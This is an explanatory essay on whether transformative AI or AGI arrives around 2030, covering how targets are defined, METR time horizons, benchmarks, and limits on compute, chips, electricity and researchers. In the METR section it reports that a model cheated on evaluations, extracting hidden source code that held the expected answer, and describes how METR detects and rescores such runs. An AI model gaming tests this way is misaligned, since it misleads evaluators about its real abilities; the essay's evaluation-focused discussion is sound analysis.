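# Will transformative AI arrive around 2030? The evidence for and against, and how to judge a claimed expert consensus

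## What is being forecast, and what a forecast date means

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, or of influence on the world. Much of the current debate is about the years around 2030. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable systems, all talk about timelines of a few years. Benjamin Todd collected their statements in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He thinks the executives are too optimistic, but still puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2035 above one half. Other groups expect timelines of decades. AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median in the Forecasting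 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is 2050, for a strict version of AGI.

The date matters because some plans take years to carry out. Building a power station, setting up a regulator or earning a medical degree can take most of a decade, and someone who expects AI to do most intellectual work by 2030 would start different projects from someone who expects it in mid-century. Acting on a forecast doesn't require certainty, which Todd illustrates with an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. It would be unwise to board even though the other 70% disagree. The comparison suits precautions better than choices that are hard to undo, since a student who abandons a degree because they expect such AI in 2029 loses out if it arrives in 2050.

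Before anyone can weigh these dates against each other, though, they have to be dates for the same event, and mostly they are not.

### The targets

Transformative AI is the broadest of the terms. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used it in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined it numerically as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in a little over three at 25%.

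That definition doesn't depend on how the AI works or how broad its abilities are. AGI, by contrast, is defined by its abilities, roughly as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. AGI could exist for years without transforming much if it cost too much to run or if regulators kept it out of most workplaces. A system well short of AGI might still have transformative effects, for instance by speeding up AI research.

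Usage of "AGI" varies as well. OpenAI's definition, which Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, quotes, is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Plumbing is economically valuable work. Todd's version leaves it out. The targets that come up most often in forecasts differ along the same lines:

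| Target | What counts as arrival | Robotics? | Cost limit? | Actual use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the AI Impacts surveys | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | No, feasibility is enough |
| Full automation of labour, in the same surveys | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | Cheaper than people | No, feasibility is enough |
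| "General AI", on the forecasting website Metaculus | One system meets four set conditions | Yes | None | No |
| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey | A system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the human cost | It must be on sale |
| Automated coder, from the AI Futures Project | AI can take over the coding work of a leading AI company | No | None in the short definition | No, it could stay inside one company |
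| AGI, in Todd's sense | A system does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | No | None | No |

The difference between "every" and "almost all" matters more than it may seem. If people remained better than AI at just one kind of cognitive work, such as running a year-long fraud investigation, HLMI would be delayed for as long as that lasted, but Todd's AGI could still arrive.

To count as "general AI" on Metaculus, a system must survive two hours of questioning by judges trying to tell it from a person, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, and solve interview-style programming problems. Todd finds these conditions both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so the model car requirement could keep a system from counting as general AI until well after software can do most remote jobs. But none of the tests requires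 long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do an office job.

Of the forecasts discussed here, LEAP (the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) uses the strictest definition of AGI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Lee, 2026), which compares how different groups define their targets, reports that LEAP's definition includes a ceiling on cost. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so their answer is partly a forecast of opinion. The date would be later if experts were slow to accept that AGI had arrived.

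The automated coder, at the other end, is a milestone on the way to something larger. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI progresses from full coding automation to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe that progress as taking one year. Someone who thinks it would take twenty could accept the scenario's date for the automated coder and reject everything that follows.

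Even carefully worded questions can get answers that are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so HLMI and full automation of labour ought to arrive at about the same time, but the researchers in Grace's survey put full automation decades later. Todd suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people still work in jobs such as the priesthood, or that they may not have thought hard about the questions. If the second explanation is right, the year a survey produces depends partly on phrasing and isn't reliable to within a decade.

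One remedy is to compare only people who are forecasting nearly the same thing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did this with researchers who had each published at least two dated forecasts with confidence intervals. They were all forecasting roughly when machines will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The comparison leaves out most of the well-known forecasters, because they seldom give precise enough forecasts.

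### One set of beliefs, three dates

The targets alone can produce most of a public disagreement. Take an invented forecaster, Ana, who thinks that coding will fall first because software can check code cheaply. She expects long and badly defined office projects to take about five years more, and cheap robots that can do everything else to take until mid-century. Her (equally invented) probabilities look like this:

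| Target | By end of 2029 | By end of 2034 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| Almost all cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| HLMI | 4% | 15% | 50% |

The probabilities in each column fall from top to bottom, as they must, because any machine that meets a lower row also meets the rows above it. If three journalists asked Ana when "human-level AI" will arrive, she could truthfully answer 2029, 2034 or 2050, depending on what each of them meant. Printed side by side without the targets, her answers would look like the views of an enthusiast, a moderate and a sceptic.

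Conversely, two people who both say 2034 may disagree completely if one means an automated coder and the other means HLMI.

A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a 2023 interview in which Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for an estimate of when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei replied, "It depends on the thresholds." He thought a model that seems like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. That threshold is much lower than any in the table of targets.

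### Medians, conditions and windows

Each of Ana's three dates is a median, the year by which she gives a 50% chance of arrival. A median isn't necessarily the most likely year, and it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Of two people with a median of 2034, one might give a 10% chance of arrival by 2030 and the other 40%. Anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 needs the probability of arrival by then, which the median doesn't provide.

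Todd gives about 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI able to transform the world arrives within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario that runs to the end of 2035, and 30% to everything else. His median therefore falls in the early 2030s. It would be wrong to report that he "expects AGI by 2030", since he thinks it somewhat more likely not to happen by then, but 40% is also too high to report that he dismisses it. He adds that the figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, which is a reason not to argue over small differences.

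Those percentages also hold only "absent a major pause". To get an overall probability, a reader has to estimate the chance of a pause and the chance that the fast scenario happens despite one. If those were 25% and 4%, for illustration, the 40% would become 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 4%, or 31%. Company leaders attach conditions too. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". The uncertainty is in whether it will continue, but newspapers tend to leave out that condition.

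A forecast can also be conditional on arrival. Lee reports that LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median of 2050 applies only to the cases where that happens. If we treat the experts as one forecaster, the chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050. People who quote "2050" as the experts' median usually leave out that condition.

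Date ranges cause a different confusion. Todd calls 2028–2032 the moment of truth. He argues that spending, chip production and research staff cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so by about then either AI will be helping to sustain its own progress or progress will slow. On this view, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is unusually high now and drops later. This is not a prediction that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032. Someone could accept the argument and still think that AGI will probably not arrive in that window, and that the wait could then be long. Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, since some writers mean before the year begins and others mean before it ends.

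### A forecast that nobody can score

This arithmetic can't be applied to a forecast that doesn't define what it predicts, and a prominent forecast of this kind appeared in October 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review of AI with a list of predictions, which he grades a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has nine entries. Eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents, but the ninth is only "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

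The list doesn't define AGI. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the review, Benaich (2026) writes that fully autonomous self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated". We can't tell whether his idea of AGI doesn't require it or whether he expects it within the year. The only explanation Lee found was that progress is very fast.

This is a pity, because the report has an unusually good record of grading its own forecasts. Since 2018 it has graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One miss from the latest round shows why thresholds help. The 2025 edition predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Some people did shop through agents, but the graders could not establish either figure, so they recorded a miss. Readers could still learn from it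 that agent shopping had started but was small.

In defence of "AGI 2027", Lee suggests that it may be more of an anniversary flourish than a measurement, and notes that because people disagree about what AGI is, the choice of definition largely determines the answer. That is why forecasters, including sceptics, have to choose a definition in advance. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. On wording alone, he and Benaich could both claim at the end of 2027 to have been right. Marcus does, however, track AI systems against a set of named tasks, which provides a firmer test.

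### How AI systems learn

Understanding the evidence about dates requires some familiarity with how companies build these systems. A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next part of a text, and a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of pieces of data, the result is a large language model.

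"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. More compute has brought fairly regular improvements. Researchers call this pattern in past data a scaling law, though it is not a law of nature. Better algorithms also let the same chips achieve more. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how far each unit goes. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year and each unit goes three times as far, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

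Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. In one form, people rate the model's answers and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they liked. The form behind much recent progress uses problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the result, and if it's correct, training adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this mostly failed because models hardly ever reached a correct answer, which left little to reinforce. It began to work well in 2024.

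It works best where answers are easy to check, above all in mathematics and programming, and less well in fields like business strategy, where there is no set of correct answers to check against. Much of the disagreement about 2030 is over how much this matters. Sceptics expect AI to stay weak at long, vague projects that depend on a lot of background knowledge, which make up a large part of most professional jobs. Todd replies that skills carry over to other fields (OpenAI's o1 model got better at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it) and that models can help grade answers, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one.

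Companies can also get better answers by paying for a model to reason longer before it replies. Todd estimates that paying 100,000 times more might bring an ability forward by about two years. AI may therefore be able to do a task well before it can do it for less than a person's wage, which is why the table of targets has columns on cost.

An AI agent is a model with a memory and access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. It makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result, revises the plan and carries on until it finishes or gives up. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task only about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to about 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore suddenly make a useless agent useful, and any claim about how long a task AI can handle needs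 to include a success rate. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

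## Extrapolating the trend in what AI systems can do

The most cited argument for a date around 2030 extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has been doubling every few months, and a few more years at that rate would take it from hours to months and then to a year. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart of this trend for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

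### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two reasons for measuring tasks by how long they take humans. AI agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, and the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks its results, describes the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then has an AI agent attempt every task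 six times.

Next, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, the predicted chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. The two can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%.

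A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

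### The series so far

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's 50% time horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last two rows of this table come from later results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
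| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured by May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week (success rate presumably 50%) |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold, which is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year, with a possible acceleration from 2024. The figure now usually given for the period since 2024 is a doubling every four months, or eightfold a year.

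These estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models hadn't changed. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks than before, and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. The difference between the two estimates was within the margin of error, but it shows how imprecise these figures are.

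METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for work that software can check, but models remained weaker on tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

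### From hours to a working year

Todd's 80,000 Hours article estimates that the best models can complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. He dates the figure to September 2026, but METR last added a model to the older chart in May, so it is safer to count from May. A working month is about 167 hours, and log₂(167 ÷ 3) is 5.8, so the time horizon has to double 5.8 times to reach a month.

| Target | Doublings needed from 3 hours | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
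|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

The starting value has little effect on the dates in the table. If it were four hours, they would be less than two months earlier at the faster rate and about three months earlier at the slower one. But the choice of doubling time changes the work-year date by more than two years.

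The November figures give earlier dates. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach a work-month in spring 2027 and a work-year in spring 2028, presumably at 50% reliability.

None of these dates is for AGI. Todd thinks a model able to do month-long tasks on METR's suite may be nearly as productive as a human machine learning engineer, and that companies could run millions of copies to speed up AI research. He also thinks a model able to do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier office work lasting days or weeks, which he calls close to AGI but not quite there. The argument therefore depends on coding ability carrying over to other kinds of work, which the horizon data alone can't establish.

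### A broader index, and benchmarks that don't last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from about 40 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra.

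The index has followed a similar path to the time horizon. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes steady growth from 2022 to 2024 and growth two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, though it notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. A doubling every four months would therefore correspond to a rise of about 15 points a year, close to Epoch's own estimate of 14 to 15 for recent growth.

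The agreement between the two measures suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it is weak independent confirmation because both rely on work that is easy to score. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several metrics and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

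It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026. In May, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the existing ECI trend. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also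 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the case.

A more basic difficulty with reading a rate of progress off any such line is that nobody has shown that a point on the ECI, or a percentage point on a test, is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, the way a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" lack the unit they need. Time horizons have less of this problem than most measures, since an hour of human work means something outside the test. But it is still an assumption that going from one month to two is as hard as going from one hour to two. Some people expect the later doublings to be easier, because a model that can manage a month-long project may already have most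 of the skills for a year-long one.

Hard benchmarks have also become too easy for AI systems soon after release. Epoch designed Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, to stay beyond the reach of AI systems, but GPT-6 Astra saturated it (got nearly everything right) in September 2026, little more than a year after Epoch released it. Todd had forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described its own larger test suite as nearly saturated, weeks after introducing it.

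People who expected slow progress on these tests were wrong by years. But the tests cover the skills that reinforcement learning trains best, those that software can check, so high scores are much weaker evidence about skills that software can't check.

### What an error in the measurements would cost

Many criticisms of METR's chart amount to a claim that its horizons are too long by some factor. Because the horizons grow exponentially, even a large factor causes a fairly short delay. If real horizons are ten times shorter than the measured ones, AI needs 3.3 extra doublings, which take 13 months at the faster growth rate and 23 at the slower one. A hundredfold error adds 27 or 47 months. An error in the growth rate matters much more, so it helps to ask whether each criticism affects the length of the horizons or how fast they grow.

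METR's human baseliners had never seen the code. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might need a tenth of the time in some cases. That is the tenfold error just described, which would move the work-month date from April 2028 to about May 2029. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the baseliners were a very small and biased sample. Both problems mostly affect the level of the trend. They would also affect its slope if the error grew with task length, which is plausible because familiarity with a project probably saves more time over a month than over ten minutes.

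The 50% success rate attracts the most criticism. Marcus objects that it ignores reliability, which he considers the central weakness of these systems. A second try often won't fix a failure, either. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

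METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher levels. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The formula allows a rough estimate. If 16 hours and three hours are the 50% and 80% points of one curve, β is about 0.83, and the curve crosses 95% at 27 minutes and 99% at less than four minutes. Starting from that 99% horizon, a model would do month-long tasks with 99% reliability in early 2030 at the faster rate, or around the end of 2032 at the slower one. These dates are unreliable because they extend a fitted curve far beyond its data, but they suggest that the argument still holds if high reliability is required, with its dates two or three years later.

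Two further problems make it unclear how much the recent points on the chart mean. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models had begun to complete nearly everything. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026 METR was labelling every value above 16 hours unreliable. The longer tasks added in November address this, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on them, and such estimates are less reliable than timings.

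The other problem is that models cheat on the tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may hide tasks it could have done honestly. METR uses software and human reviewers to find suspicious runs and rescore them. It notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Cheating makes a single model's score doubtful, but it can hardly explain the growth in horizons from minutes to hours over three years.

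### Messy work

The objection that could most weaken the extrapolation is that the tasks are too clean. They are self-contained, they state what counts as success, and a program can score them. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks involves working with or against anyone else, few require the agent to ration a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

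METR replies that AI performance improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks in its suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The data there are less robust, but METR reports similar exponential trends from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

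Suppose AI's time horizons in some messy office job are a hundred times shorter than in coding. AI would reach month-long tasks in that job in mid-2030 if horizons double every four months, or in 2033 if they double every seven. The slower rate deserves more weight than it usually gets, because Epoch found the recent acceleration mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If AI improves even more slowly at messy work, we can't use METR's chart to estimate when it will reach month-long tasks there.

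Naam argues that AI performance on real work does improve more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes and nine minutes respectively. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Gaps of that size would by themselves mean a delay of about 20 months at the faster rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies. OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At roughly that level of success, task length more than doubled in seven months. AI may be getting better at occasionally finishing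 long pieces of real work much faster than it is getting better at doing short pieces dependably, and it would need to be dependable to replace staff.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a finite date. It did not choose an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where it would level off. Forecasters therefore can't use the good fit so far to work out whether growth will start to slow in one year or ten.

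The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to companies expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Todd thinks reinforcement learning already uses the majority of training compute, so its share has little room left to grow. November's figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, though the predicted period doesn't end for another year.

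If the slower pace returns, AI systems would become able to do work-year tasks in late 2031, according to the table. The last few doublings would then have to come after 2030, when Todd expects the growth behind the earlier doublings to be slowing.

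## How long computing power, chips and research staff can keep growing

AI has progressed quickly while companies have multiplied the computing power and research staff behind it. Todd focuses on the years around 2030 because he expects growth in these inputs to slow by then, so his argument depends on how soon each one reaches a limit.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Two of the factors behind this growth can't last much longer.

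Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months rarely makes sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Leading models will reach that limit around 2027. In the Epoch podcast *AI in 2040*, Sevilla and Edelman estimate that training compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year without longer runs.

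The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total supply.

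The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than it was. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

The companies' spending shows no slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI. Some of that money pays for higher prices, though. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although chips that old normally get cheaper.

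### Chips and the machines that make them

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones, so AI chip production could grow quickly by displacing phone chips. Todd estimates that AI now uses about half of that capacity. If AI's share doubles again, AI chip production can then grow only as fast as TSMC can build new factories.

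New fabs need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only one company, ASML, supplies the ones needed for AI chips. Drawing on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Todd suggests that even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. He also assumes that chips become 30% more efficient each year. The compute available for AI would then grow by only about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

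The 50% is a rough figure. Epoch finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, and using that instead of Todd's 30% would give growth of 79%, still far below the recent pace. Performance per dollar isn't quite the right measure, though, because the limit here is how many chips the factories can make.

Larger expansions also take longer. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning an expansion and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, building a data centre one to two years, and building a cutting-edge fab four to five. Epoch projected in 2025 that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if its compute stock kept growing 2.2 times a year, but that longer lead times would delay this to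 about 2035. That projection now looks somewhat pessimistic, since OpenAI's spending has grown faster than Epoch assumed. Some projects are also completed much faster than usual. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Fabs are harder to speed up, and Epoch estimates that TSMC's Arizona fab took about three years to build, not counting permits.

### Electricity and data

In 2024 Epoch's researchers estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. The ranges in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* are wide:

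| Limit | Largest possible training run, compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using several US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Unavoidable delays within the training process | 150,000 to 5 million times |

They concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible, which is about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electricity supply would be the first limit reached. The run would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 megawatts of power. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also judged that the limits on power, data and investment could be overcome by 2030.

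Companies may not choose to train a model that large. Sevilla and Edelman expect the largest training run of the decade to be about half that size. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. To reach Sevilla and Edelman's figure by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 2.6 times a year, so their forecast already assumes a marked slowdown from the fivefold trend.

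After 2030, electricity supply becomes a national problem. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take them to 40%. Companies could afford to pay two or three times the normal price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. But they would still have to wait for power stations to be built, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay that.

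Text could run short sooner. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a training run only 200 times the size of GPT-4's might need 400 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including low-quality text. Companies can reuse text several times, which would make up the shortfall for a while. Todd thinks reinforcement learning has largely solved the problem, because a model can attempt 100,000 maths problems and the company can train its successor on the correct solutions. But that works best where a program can check the answers, so a shortage of text might still slow AI progress in other fields.

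### Algorithms and researchers

Better algorithms have contributed nearly as much as extra compute. Todd estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year, slightly below Epoch's figure, and that algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

The contribution from algorithms is much harder to measure than the contribution from chips. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizons to estimate it at a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Part of the estimate depends on just two families of models, so they advise caution in applying it to others.

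Each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so a steady rate of progress takes a growing number of researchers. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that its staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued, OpenAI would have about 31,000 employees in 2030 and 330,000 in 2035, and its rivals would be recruiting from the same pool. Not all of them would be researchers, but a staff of 330,000 seems implausible.

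Todd expects the research workforce to grow quickly until about 2030 and more slowly after that, unless AI can replace researchers by then. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow work on algorithms too. He thinks that if growth in both compute and staff slowed sharply, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years.

### Why the yearly chance might fall

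A simple calculation shows how slower growth could affect the chance of AGI. It assumes that AGI requires an unknown multiple of today's effective compute, equally likely to fall in any of the next 12 powers of ten, a range invented for illustration. For comparison, effective compute rose by about five and a half powers of ten between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Twelvefold annual growth in effective compute adds log₁₀ 12, or 1.08, powers of ten a year. Four years of it cover 4.3 of the 12 powers of ten in the range, giving a 36% chance of AGI. If compute and algorithmic efficiency then each slow to 1.5-fold growth a year, effective compute grows only 2.25-fold a year. The next four years cover another 1.4 powers of ten and add just 12%. Seen from today, the average chance per year falls from 9% to 3%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the first four years, the chance for the next four is 18%, because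 the first part of the range has been ruled out.
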